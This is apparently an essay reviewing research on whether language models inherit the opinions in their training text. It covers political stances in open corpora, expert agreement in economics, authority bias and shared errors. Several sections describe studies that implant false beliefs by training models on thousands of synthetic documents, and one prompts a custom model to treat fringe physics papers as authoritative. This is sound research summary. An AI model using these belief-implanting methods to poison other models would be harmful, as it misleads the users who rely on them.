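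Researchers therefore have to fix the elicitation procedure before they compare models trained on different text, because the choice of procedure can change the size of the measured effect. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) compared two ways of implanting beliefs about fictional entities in Llama 3.3 70B. The two differed by 33.8 percentage points when measured by token probabilities, but by 15.8 points when measured by sampling and grading full answers. Using several wordings of a question is safer than using one, and they should include the negation of the claim. If new opinions in the training text raise a model's probability of a natural origin from 60% to 75%, its probability of any other origin should fall from 40% to 25%. If it stays at 40%, the training has changed how the model answers one question, and it would be misleading to say that the model has inherited a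 credence.

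## How opinion in the training text becomes a model's answer

Most developers keep their training text secret, so outsiders can't check how often it supports a given view. A few publish it, which lets researchers measure opinion in both the text and the model's answers and compare the two.

### Political opinion in three open corpora

The widest comparison of this kind concerns politics. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined three open models whose pretraining corpora hardly overlap: Pythia-12B, Falcon2-11B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 7B. They also examined OLMo 3's post-training data. They sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset and used two language models to label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Political documents made up 5.4% of the pretraining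 text on average. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of between 1.66 and 6.29.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
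| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Sample answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 | 0.96 |
| Preference data | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 | 0.93 |

These ratios may understate the imbalance, because the two models identified 59% of the left-leaning articles but 75% of the right-leaning ones when tested on news articles that people had already labelled. A cruder count, based only on which news outlet published a document, also shows more left-leaning text, with left-leaning outlets supplying 1.34% of the documents in RefinedWeb and right-leaning outlets 0.22%.

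A left-right label is too coarse to compare with a model's answers, so Ceron and colleagues also scored stances on eight policy issues, including migration, environmental protection, the welfare state, and law and order. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each document supported or opposed a policy. If S documents support it and O oppose it, the stance of the dataset is

(S − O) / (S + O)

so 700 supporting documents and 300 opposing ones give 0.4. To score the models, they took 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, for example that childcare should be free at least three days a week. Each statement came in 72 versions, which included paraphrases, a negation and a reversal of its meaning, and the model answered each version 30 times. Constant agreement with a policy scores 1, constant disagreement −1, and an even split 0.

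The last column of the table shows the correlation between the two sets of scores across the eight issues. The average correlation, which also covers the final version of OLMo 3, is 0.88. Pythia's figure is not statistically significant, because the model gave many unusable answers. The training text generally took its weakest stance on law and order, and so did the models.

This supports the premise that text about disputed questions expresses opinion, and the opinion leans the same way in corpora that different teams assembled. The link from a corpus to its own model is less secure. Eight issues make only eight data points, so the 95% confidence interval for Falcon2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The four pretraining corpora are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their stances. If RefinedWeb and Dolma 3 agree to that extent, the correlation r between Falcon2's answers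 and OLMo 3's corpus can't be low either:

r ≥ 0.88 × 0.96 − √[(1 − 0.88²)(1 − 0.96²)] ≈ 0.71

The comparison therefore can't show that a model follows its own corpus more closely than it follows opinion on the web in general. Correlation also doesn't measure scale. A model would correlate perfectly with its corpus even if its stances were all twice as strong, or all half as strong, as those in the corpus.

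These results have two further limits as evidence about inheritance. First, the scores measure attitudes to policies rather than probabilities. No trial or poll could settle whether childcare ought to be free, so there is no correct credence to compare the model with, and no way to say how far opinion should have moved it. Second, Ceron and colleagues did not alter the corpora, and they point out that their correlations do not establish that different text would have produced different answers.

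### Changing the news a model learns from

*Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (Chu, Andreas and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that did change the text. The researchers trained separate copies of BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words, each on a week of coronavirus coverage from CNN, Fox News, The New York Times or NPR. They then turned questions from Pew Research Center surveys in spring 2020 into sentences with a gap, such as one that describes closing most businesses as either "necessary" or "unnecessary". They scored each word by dividing its probability after the extra training by its probability before, so a word that rose from 10% to 15% would score 1.5.

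These scores correlated at 0.458 with the share of each outlet's audience that gave the corresponding answer, compared with 0.274 for the original BERT. A much simpler model, which counts short sequences of words, reached only 0.237 after training on the same news, so BERT had probably learned more than stock phrases from the coverage. The scores predicted opinion better among audiences who followed the news closely.

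Training BERT on extra news from an outlet clearly moved it towards the views of that outlet's audience. Fox News and The New York Times expressed different opinions about the pandemic and also chose different facts to report. BERT learned from both the opinions and the choice of facts, so the shift may not count as inheriting a media consensus.

Government control of the press comes closer to isolating opinion, since a censor can change what newspapers print without changing the evidence. In one of six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote more favourably about governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Waight and colleagues describe that result as correlational, and such countries differ in many other ways. The researchers also asked commercial models the same questions about China's institutions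 and leaders in Chinese and English, and the Chinese answers were more positive. The institutions are the same in either language, so if the two answers disagree about a fact, the model has given the wrong weight to the opinion in its training text for at least one language.

### Documents that assert a false claim

Researchers can also invent a consensus. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested 24 false claims, including that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F and that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. For each claim, they used a language model to write about 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They then mixed these documents with the same number of ordinary web pages and trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the result, much as in pretraining.

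For most claims, the trained model usually answered in line with the falsehood even when the task touched on it only indirectly, as when a user asks for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Telling the model that its recent training contained something false reduced its acceptance only slightly. The model also still affirmed most claims after four rounds of argument with another model. In a separate test on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference. Models accepted claims that contradict basic science less consistently. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

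Slocum and colleagues then varied the number of documents and how often they repeated each one. Models rarely accepted a claim after training on 500 documents. They usually began to accept it at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, with more absurd claims requiring more documents. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as supplying new ones, provided the total amount of training stayed the same. For one absurd claim, however, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 and showing each about 20 times lowered acceptance from 80% to 50%.

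When the training set contained only paraphrases of a single text, the model still gave the false answer to direct questions, but it applied the claim much less often to related ones. Many rewritten copies of one wire story might therefore change the probability a model states without much changing the other answers that should depend on it. A researcher who asked only the direct question would overestimate how much those other answers had changed.

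The apparent reliability of the sources made little difference. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to attribute the claim to well-known people and institutions, then to invented ones, and then to no identifiable source. All three versions were equally effective. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced acceptance on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

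A sound reasoner would give a claim more weight when respected institutions repeat it. So V, the factor by which a change in opinion should multiply the odds, ought to be larger for the documents with famous names than for the anonymous ones. If the model's odds moved equally far in both cases, at least one of the moves was the wrong size, which looks like inheritance. But a judge model scored only whether answers agreed with the false claim, which could hide a difference in credence. The invented documents also never contradicted one another, whereas training text on any real dispute does conflict. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models learn to favour trustworthy-looking documents when there is such a conflict.

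The probability that the original model gave to the false version of a fact, relative to the true version, mattered much more than the sources. It explained nearly 60% of the variation in later acceptance on most tests. A sound reasoner would show a similar pattern, unlike a model that merely counted the new documents, because the same new evidence leaves an initially implausible claim less probable than a plausible one.

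This evidence shows that training text can cause a model to accept a claim, which correlations alone cannot establish. It isolates opinion less well than the experiment on first-person reactions, because the documents contained invented evidence and arguments as well as assertions.

Beliefs from training are also harder to dislodge than beliefs from a prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with a statement of the relevant fact before each document, so that the model would accept any new fact placed in the same position. On simple questions about facts absent from training, the share of answers that treated the fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000. But when a user challenged the fact, models trained on 10,000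 documents about that fact alone held to it more often than models given it in the prompt.

In the same experiments, training on one false fact also made models worse at telling real names from invented ones. Models may therefore accept implanted beliefs partly because this training makes them more likely to accept claims in general. A real corpus with a few thousand mistaken articles among billions would not necessarily have that effect.

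### When training does more than count answers

A model that reproduced the frequency of each answer in its training text would inherit the prevailing opinion almost automatically. Krestnikov's small models did slightly better than matching those frequencies when the errors in mathematical solutions were random, but usually not when the errors all followed one false rule.

It is easy to exaggerate a preference of this kind. Suppose that an error can take four equally likely forms. A model that only matches frequencies gives the correct answer 50% and each form of the error 12.5%. In a comparison with any single error, the correct answer wins by four to one, although the model has no preference for the truth. To avoid this, Krestnikov added up the probabilities of all the possible errors:

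share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σᵢ P(errorᵢ)]

Frequency matching now gives exactly 50%. For the largest of these models, counting only the particular error in the corpus would have raised the correct solution's share from 59% to 77.6%.

Krestnikov first explained the preference by compression, but has since withdrawn this account as a tested mechanism. A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, because likely text takes fewer bits to store. A correct rule needs storing once and covers every problem, whereas each random error needs its own entry, so the truth should be easier to learn. A consistent false rule would take about as little space as the true one, which would explain why the preference disappeared. The account also predicts that models will resist a false rule more strongly when it takes more numbers to store. But when the rule grew from 1 stored number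 to 64, the share of the correct answer fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

The correct answer's share did depend on whether the model could predict the error. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer received 54 to 57% when errors were random and 49 to 51% when they followed one rule. In another version, the errors varied but a digit in the problem determined which one appeared, and the share fell to between 43 and 45%. The models may have learned the arithmetic less well in that version, so the drop doesn't prove that they had come to favour the errors.

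Frequency still had a strong effect throughout. When 60% of the solutions followed one false rule, a model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90% of pairs. Random errors had less effect. With one correct solution for every four wrong ones, the correct answer received 31 to 36% of the probability, depending on whether the comparison controlled for length. It would have received 20% if probability had matched frequency.

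Errors in real text may also cluster by source, and a model can exploit that. Someone who writes that the Moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to write that the Earth is flat. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, worked out how much a text predictor gains by noticing. In their toy model, each example contains two statements, such as the capital of one country and the capital of another. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both answers are random. A predictor that ignores the first statement can give the correct ending of the second a probability of only about ρ. One that checks the first statement knows whether to expect a correct ending or a random one. When there are very many possible answers, this knowledge lowers the average penalty by

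H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

The loss falls by 0.69 when half the examples are true and by 0.06 when 99% are. Ordinary next-token training therefore rewards a model for tracking how reliable a source is, even though nobody labels any statement as true or false.

Small models trained on such examples learned to do this, but slowly. With 99% of examples true, they memorised the correct answers within the first 1,000 batches of training and began to separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500. The separation was linear, meaning that one weighted sum of the model's activations could tell them apart. In the simplest version of the model, it compares the answer it has memorised with the answer it reads. When the two match, their contributions partly cancel, leaving smaller activations than a mismatch would. The next step rescales the activations to a fixed size, so it amplifies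 what remains more after a match, which makes the following prediction more confident.

The predictions of Meta's Llama 3 8B also depend on how reliable the preceding text is. Ravfogel and colleagues found that the correct ending of a sentence was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. They then took the average difference between the model's activations for true and false statements and added it to the activations for a new sentence. This tended to make the correct ending more likely, even after false sentences.

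The hypothesis that models learn truthful personas leads to a similar prediction. Joshi and colleagues tested it with simulated writers who used invented arithmetic symbols, each with a true and a false meaning. In one corpus, two writers used the true meanings at least 80% of the time, and the other two used them at most 20% of the time. A model trained on this kind of text could use a new writer's reliability on some symbols to infer how that writer would use others. The inference became erratic when each writer was reliable about a different set of symbols, so that no group was truthful in general.

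How far this applies to real corpora depends on how strongly errors cluster in them, and there is little direct evidence. Ravfogel and colleagues examined 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Both events were false in 0.09% of pairs drawn from the same article, about twice the rate expected by chance. But the annotators labelled an event false if the article presented it as not having happened, such as a meeting that never took place, so an accurate article can contain many events labelled false.

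These experiments show that next-token training can produce something better than a tally of opinions, which weakens the inference that a model's credences mirror the opinions in its training text. They give less support to the idea that models track evidence. In the toy model, the "true" answer is the one that appears most often for a given subject, as it is for the capital of France. On the origin of COVID-19, a model that learned this way could treat writers who usually agree with the majority as reliable, and then give extra weight to their views on the origin. It would inherit the consensus of a more select group, for reasons that have little to do with evidence about the virus.

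### What is true and what sounds true

The corpus contains both popular belief and expert opinion, which often differ. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested which one a model follows at different points in pretraining. They showed it examples that were obviously true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. Then they asked about 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than a year there, and 277 items based on common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. A model that judges claims by how plausible they sound would do well on the examples and badly on the test.

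During training, OLMo 3 moved back and forth between answers that were true and answers that merely sounded true. Wen and colleagues saw the same instability, sometimes very sudden, in several other tests. In one, the answers to the example sums ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model had to solve the next sum instead of continuing the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion, while its results on standard benchmarks stayed stable. Averaging five neighbouring versions of the model reduced the swings but did not remove them. Larger models gave the better kind of answer more often.

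The training text was in random order, so the mix of opinion and evidence was practically the same before and after each swing. A model's answer can therefore change a good deal even when that mix does not. Anyone comparing two models trained on different text may mistake this instability for an effect of the text unless they know how much one model's answers vary between neighbouring versions.

Like Alpaca after its training on truthful answers, a model that answers the Mercury question correctly may only be following experts instead of popular belief, without considering any astronomical evidence.

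Sanchez compared model probabilities directly with popular belief, using 13 items based on the "Mandela effect", in which many people share the same false memory. Pythia models tended to be more confident about the false memories that more people hold. The rank correlation was 0.72 for the model with 1 billion parameters and 0.65 for two others. This confidence is closer to an inherited credence than a policy stance is, but 13 items is a small sample, and the token probability of a phrase partly measures how often people write it. On a separate test of telling truth from falsehood, accuracy rose from 71% for the smallest Pythia model to 92% for the largest, so models can evidently assign a high probability to a popular mistake and still become better at identifying facts.

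### What post-training changes

One objection to the first premise of the argument for inheritance is that later training could replace the opinions a model learned in pretraining. Researchers can check this with OLMo 3 because its developers released versions of the model from each stage of training, along with most of the data.

The first stage of post-training uses sample answers, and the second uses preference data, which are pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. Only about 2.5% of these documents are political, less than half the share in pretraining, but the political ones are more one-sided. The stance in the sample answers was significantly stronger than in the four pretraining corpora combined on five of the eight issues, and the stance in the preference data was significantly stronger on three. But Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's stances pointed in the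 same direction at every stage. The correlation between data and model rose from 0.91 at the end of pretraining to 0.96 after the sample answers, and was 0.93 after the preference data. With only eight issues, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

The stances became stronger after pretraining, perhaps because the model learned from the more one-sided text or became better at following instructions. A base model often answers the same question inconsistently, which pulls its score towards zero even if it has a clear leaning. Post-training could make that leaning more visible without making it more extreme. The stance score does not distinguish between these two explanations.

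OLMo 3 gives the objection little support on politics. Its post-training data leaned the same way as its pretraining data, though, and a model whose two kinds of data disagreed would be a harder test. Fine-tuning can push against a model's existing answers, as Joshi and colleagues showed when they made Alpaca either more or less truthful. About 160 questions and answers were enough to produce the full gain in truthfulness, while training on ordinary trivia questions produced none. Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents to implant one false claim. The models and measures differ, but changing which of the views in its training text a model gives seems much easier than teaching it a new one.

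If so, the developer's choice of sample answers may determine whose consensus appears in the model's answers. The last stage of OLMo 3's post-training, which was mostly about mathematics and code, did not change how closely its stances correlated with the preference data. Rewarding the model for correct forecasts might have a different effect, but none of these stages did that.

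## Contested scientific questions and the weight given to authority

Claims about vaccines, viruses or the effects of a minimum wage are true or false, unlike policy preferences, and surveys of expert opinion exist for many of them. How much weight a model should give expert opinion depends on who is disagreeing. Scientists largely agree about climate change, but part of the public disagrees with them. Specialists disagree with one another about the origin of COVID-19. Other established fields have a fringe literature that most of their members never read.

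### Settled science and sceptical users

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether language models back away from a settled finding to please a user who doubts it. The study analysed 135,000 answers from small versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral to questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution. The questions stayed the same while the user's remarks ranged from neutral to strongly sceptical. None of the models began to present the two sides as equally credible. On climate change, phrases that assert the consensus became almost three times as frequent in Llama's answers and also increased in Qwen's. Mistral's answers hardly changed, perhaps because the model barely represented the user's scepticism. A probe of the models' activations distinguished neutral users from strongly sceptical ones perfectly for Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time for Mistral.

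Llama was less consistent about vaccines, using slightly fewer such phrases to rebut common myths when the user was sceptical. These results measure how emphatically a model speaks, which can increase without any change in its credence.

Even in a settled field, experts hold many claims with little confidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, attaches a confidence level to many sentences in its reports, based on the evidence and how much experts agree. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, removed these labels from 300 sentences and asked models to choose between low, medium, high and very high. Without search, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the right label for 48.7% of the sentences, compared with 36.2% for three educated people with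 no expertise in climate. Nearly all the models overestimated the experts' confidence, especially for sentences labelled low or medium, and longer reasoning increased this overconfidence. With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 89.3%, but a search can find the original sentence with its label.

The reports came out in 2021 and 2022, so models from 2025 were very probably trained on them. The low scores without search suggest that models retain the IPCC's conclusions better than its confidence in them. If so, a model could inherit a consensus but be more certain of it than the experts are. The task covered only the experts' confidence, though, so the results don't show the models' own credences.

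### Questions that divide experts

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's survey of specialists on the origin of COVID-19, 51% saw major gaps in what is known, and only 12% thought no more research was necessary. In January 2025 the CIA announced that it considered a laboratory origin more likely, with "low confidence". According to Fortune (2025), the assessment did not result from any new intelligence. Such an announcement changes opinion while adding almost nothing to the public evidence, so it is useful for testing whether models inherit consensus probabilities. The agency may know things that the public doesn't, so how far its view should move a reader is debatable, but its low confidence suggests that V is not much above 1.

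No published study appears to have compared models' probabilities with the specialists' 77%. The company Opper has asked panels of models related questions as an informal demonstration. In one test, all six models answered that COVID-19 was not created in a laboratory, but in the other, the models split on whether the virus came from the Wuhan laboratory. These are different claims, because a natural virus can escape from a laboratory. One model also rejected the second claim because the question presented it as an established fact, a reason that is compatible with assigning the claim quite a high probability.

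The data from economics are much better. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, compared 15 models with panels of leading academic economists, using 45,983 responses to 885 propositions. Each model chose one of five answers, from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree", and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the economists' most common answer. The models' accuracy ranged from 45% to 65%, and 13 of the 15 scored higher than the economists, whose accuracy was 52.4%. These models could have scored higher because they absorbed the profession's prevailing view, or because they weigh the evidence with fewer individual quirks. Choosing "Agree" more often may also have helped, since the models did so in 60% of their answers and the economists in 33% of theirs.

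The models' errors grew when the economists disagreed. Gürdal and Torul conclude that models depend on a clear consensus in their training text. This is plausible, but anyone answering the same questions would show some of this pattern because of how errors are measured. If 40% of economists agree with a proposition and 35% disagree, a model that disagrees is counted as wrong even though 35% of economists gave the same answer. The confidence ratings are better evidence because they don't depend on which answer counts as right. The models' confidence averaged 7.47 out of 10, compared with 5.78 for the economists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its confidence noticeably on divisive propositions, while Grok 4.1 hardly did.

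Gürdal and Torul also found that 13 of the models agreed more readily with market-oriented economists than with interventionist ones. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, found what looks like the opposite. They collected 1,056 economic effects on which supporters of government intervention and of free markets would expect different results, such as the effect of a higher minimum wage on hiring. They described the setting of each published study to 20 models and asked for the direction of the effect. The commercial models were right about 60.8% of these effects and 74.5% of uncontested ones. They were right 72.5% of the time when the published result fitted the interventionist expectation and 64.1% of the time when it fitted the market-oriented one.

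That gap need not be a bias. The interventionist side accounted for 57.7% of the results that fitted either side, and for 59.5% of the models' predictions that did. Random guesses in the models' proportions would be right for about 59.5% of the interventionist results and 40.5% of the others. That 19-point gap would be larger than the one Lee and colleagues found, even though the guesses would favour intervention only slightly more often than the published results do. The models may simply have learned which way published results tend to go, and the test can't show whether they learned it from the results or from economists' opinions.

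Cybersecurity experts have given actual probabilities. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), models role-playing experts estimated risks to within 6% of the human figures on average, and were never off by more than 15%. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) also reports close agreement on probabilities, with one large exception where the models gave 51 to 61% and the human panels 30 to 39%. The human experts had noticed that the time people took to solve the task exaggerated its technical difficulty, and the models may have treated that time as an accurate measure. Hardly anyone publishes probabilities for questions this narrow, so the agreement probably comes more from shared information than from copying published estimates.

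### A fringe literature

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, gave a panel of models two unusual prompts about gravitational waves, ripples in spacetime which the LIGO detectors in the United States first picked up in 2015. One was a question about whether such detectors could register a symmetrical "breathing" wave. Most answers only described how the detectors work, and some contained bizarre suggestions that ignored practical facts, such as that a large detector can't be turned. The other was a request for a paper on an invented discovery, a black hole of 1,000 solar masses spiralling together with a neutron star of 10 solar masses. One or two models flagged that a neutron star can't be that heavy, but none flagged that LIGO could not have detected such a system.

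To study fringe papers, which neither question had involved, the team built a customised version of ChatGPT and gave it ten papers on gravitational waves from viXra, an online archive of alternative physics. They instructed it to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream research. Physicists scored its answers to six basic questions 0 to 2 out of 10, and ordinary ChatGPT's answers 6 to 10. For example, the customised version answered that gravitational waves exist but are not ripples in spacetime.

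Collins and colleagues argue that experts reject fringe papers using knowledge that is not written down. Physicists learn what to ignore by spending years among other physicists, and a model has no such experience. Collins and colleagues think models usually give the mainstream answer because mainstream work dominates technical text on the internet, and that a change in the balance of that text could change the answers.

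The experiment doesn't test the claim about unwritten knowledge, because the instructions told the model to do exactly what an expert would refuse to do. A fairer test would supply the ten papers with no instructions, or mixed with mainstream ones, and check whether the model discounts them. Sheer volume is also not the only possible reason for mainstream answers. The team also collected viXra papers that derive the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism, from sphere packing, knots, the golden ratio, chaos theory and other ideas. Such varied errors resemble the random errors in Krestnikov's experiments, where small models slightly favoured the truth even though it was no more frequent than the errors.

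By the same reasoning, a model should be more likely to accept a fringe idea if its supporters all state it in the same way. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, tested models on such an idea, the claim that ethnic groups have shared genetic interests which immigration harms. Evolutionary biologists reject it. They asked each model for a credibility score from 0 to 100 based on current scientific consensus. In November 2025, xAI's fast versions of Grok gave 70 to 75 without reasoning and 50 to 54 with it, while every other model gave 15 to 45. All the models scored an accepted claim and a refuted one correctly.

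The training text can't fully explain these scores. Three months later, Grok 4.1 Fast still gave 75 through xAI's API, but on the website it gave 0 in 13 of 15 attempts. The system prompt or some other setting must have caused the difference. The middling scores are also ambiguous, because the statement began with accepted biology and then drew an unsupported conclusion, and a model might have averaged the two.

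### Endorsements from experts

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, isolated the effect of authority by keeping the question fixed and changing only who supported an answer. They tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. After each question, they added a line stating that a certain person thinks the answer is, say, B. For medicine, the person ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. The endorsed answer was right in half of these prompts.

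Endorsements generally had a larger effect when the endorser had a higher rank. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly with no endorsement. Its accuracy rose to 92.4% when a physician endorsed the right answer and fell to 18.7% when a physician endorsed a wrong one. The model also became more confident in its answers after the physician's wrong endorsements.

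Mammen and colleagues describe this as authority bias, but much of it is what sound reasoning would produce. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60%, B 20%, and C and D 10% each. A physician who is right on 90% of such questions, and whose mistakes fall evenly on the other three options, then chooses B. The probability of B should become

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1/3) ≈ 87%

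If a student who is right 40% of the time chooses B, its probability should rise only to 33%, and A should remain the favourite at 50%. A reasoner who updates like this will sometimes follow a physician into a mistake, with high confidence. Whether that is worth it depends on how often physicians are right. With the accuracies above, DeepSeek-R1 gains from its deference if physicians are right on more than about 48% of the questions:

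(54.3 − 18.7) / (92.4 − 18.7) ≈ 0.48

The models also had little chance to check the endorsed answer. Mammen and colleagues took each answer directly from the token probabilities without letting the model write out any reasoning, and accuracy in algebra without an endorsement was only 18 to 36%. When a model can barely do better than guess, deferring to a professor is reasonable. Other results are harder to defend. A first-year student's endorsement lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the medical questions by 1.9 points when the endorsed answer was wrong and by 12.7 points when it was right, so the endorsement seems to have disrupted the model for reasons unrelated to its value as evidence.

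The rank of a source named in a prompt has a large effect, but Slocum and colleagues found that a claim's apparent source made little difference when the claim appeared in training documents. A model may therefore weigh a named expert's opinion sensibly in conversation and still have learned its own starting probability with little regard for who wrote the training text.

The weight models give a speaker also depends on whether the speaker suits the subject. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, showed six models vague New Age statements and attributed each to a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. People in 24 countries had found the physicist more credible, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale. The models favoured the spiritual leader in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt format. When Guan replaced the New Age terms with physics vocabulary that meant just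 as little, they favoured the physicist in ten of the twelve. Meaningless statements give little reason to believe either speaker, so the models seem to have matched each speaker to the kind of language they usually use.

In another of Guan's experiments, two villagers forecast the level of a river, and one was right in 18 weeks out of 20 while the other was right in 10. Each then supported an explanation of some local event, such as a summer fever that might come from goat pens or from the spirits of a burial ground. In five of the six models, the better forecaster's support raised the probability of a natural explanation by 18 to 30 points more than the worse forecaster's did. For spiritual explanations the difference was at most 6 points, partly because the models gave unsupported spiritual explanations probabilities of only 0 to 7%, which even a good witness can't raise far. But in four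 of those five models, the forecaster's record still mattered less for spiritual explanations than for natural ones when Guan set the story in a village where spirits exist. This distinction is reasonable, since skill at forecasting a river is poor evidence of knowledge about spirits.

### Good and bad evidence

If models track evidence, their confidence should also depend on how good the evidence is. Kim, Kim and Thorne (*From Evidence to Belief*, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 science quiz questions, each with one of several kinds of passage, and asked how confident it was in its answer.

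| Passage | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| True evidence | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| True evidence with some contradictory sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Right answer reached by a guess or faulty reasoning | 90.2% | 88.0% |
| Evidence that conflicts with the right answer | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Evidence about a different question | 86.1% | 70.0% |

True evidence raised the model's confidence and conflicting evidence lowered it, as they should. A passage about a different question lowered confidence slightly more than conflicting evidence did, though it should have had no effect. When the passage contained only a lucky guess, the model usually adopted the answer but was a little less confident than with no passage. In another test, where every passage supported the right answer, GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 were more confident when the evidence came from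 a reputable source or a controlled experiment than when it came from an anonymous post or a casual observation.

These ratings measure confidence in whichever answer the model gave, and that answer could change with the passage, so they don't track credence in one fixed claim. The models could also already answer many of the questions without the passage. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) avoids both problems. In it, the model estimates the probability of a narrow hypothesis, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one cell line, given the results of 1 to 16 earlier experiments. Few people will have published an opinion on such a hypothesis, so changes in the probability as results accumulate are much easier to attribute to evidence.

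### When the experts are wrong

Deference makes most sense when the experts have a good record on similar questions and know things the model can't check. It makes less sense once the published evidence is strong enough to judge directly, and experts can be slow to accept such evidence. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. The Australian researchers Robin Warren and Barry Marshall then found a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in the stomachs of most of their ulcer patients. Doubt was reasonable at first, because many people without ulcers also carry the bacterium. By the end of the decade, trials had found that ulcers came back far less often in patients whose treatment had eliminated the bacterium. A panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health did not recommend antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection until 1994.

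The years between the trials and the recommendation are informative because prevailing medical opinion then differed from the published evidence. A model trained only on text up to about 1990 would attribute ulcers to acid and stress if it had inherited that opinion, but would give substantial weight to the bacterium if it had tracked the evidence. Testing a current model wouldn't distinguish the two, because its training text includes the Nobel Prize that Warren and Marshall won in 2005.

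## Shared errors as a sign of inherited views

Cases like stomach ulcers are rare, but comparing errors only requires questions whose answers are now known. The same reasoning is used to spot copying in exams. Two pupils who both give the right answer may simply know the subject, but if they give the same odd wrong answer, they have probably copied.

Suppose two forecasters each get 90% of four-option questions right and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If they work independently, both are right 81% of the time and both pick the same wrong option 0.33% of the time. If one copies the other, the figures are 90% and 10%. A shared right answer is only 1.1 times as likely with copying as without it, while a shared wrong answer is 30 times as likely. The second ratio drops to 10 if one wrong option is so tempting that both forecasters choose it whenever they are wrong. Misleading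 evidence can also lead independent forecasters to the same wrong answer.

### Economic expectations from the news

Economists have studied the errors of professional forecasters and investors for decades, so those errors are a good standard for comparison. An early test, Bybee's *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (2023), used 300 Wall Street Journal articles from each month between 1984 and 2021. For each article, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered whether the news would increase or decrease a quantity such as the S&P 500 share index, or whether the effect was uncertain. Bybee subtracted the number of "decrease" answers from the number of "increase" answers and divided by the total of the two to get one figure per month or quarter.

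These figures rose and fell with the expectations people reported in surveys at the time. For the stock market, the correlation was 0.35 with a survey of individual investors and 0.59 with a survey of chief financial officers, about as high as the usual correlation between two such surveys. The model's answers also matched changes in the average forecast of the Survey of Professional Forecasters for 11 of 13 economic quantities.

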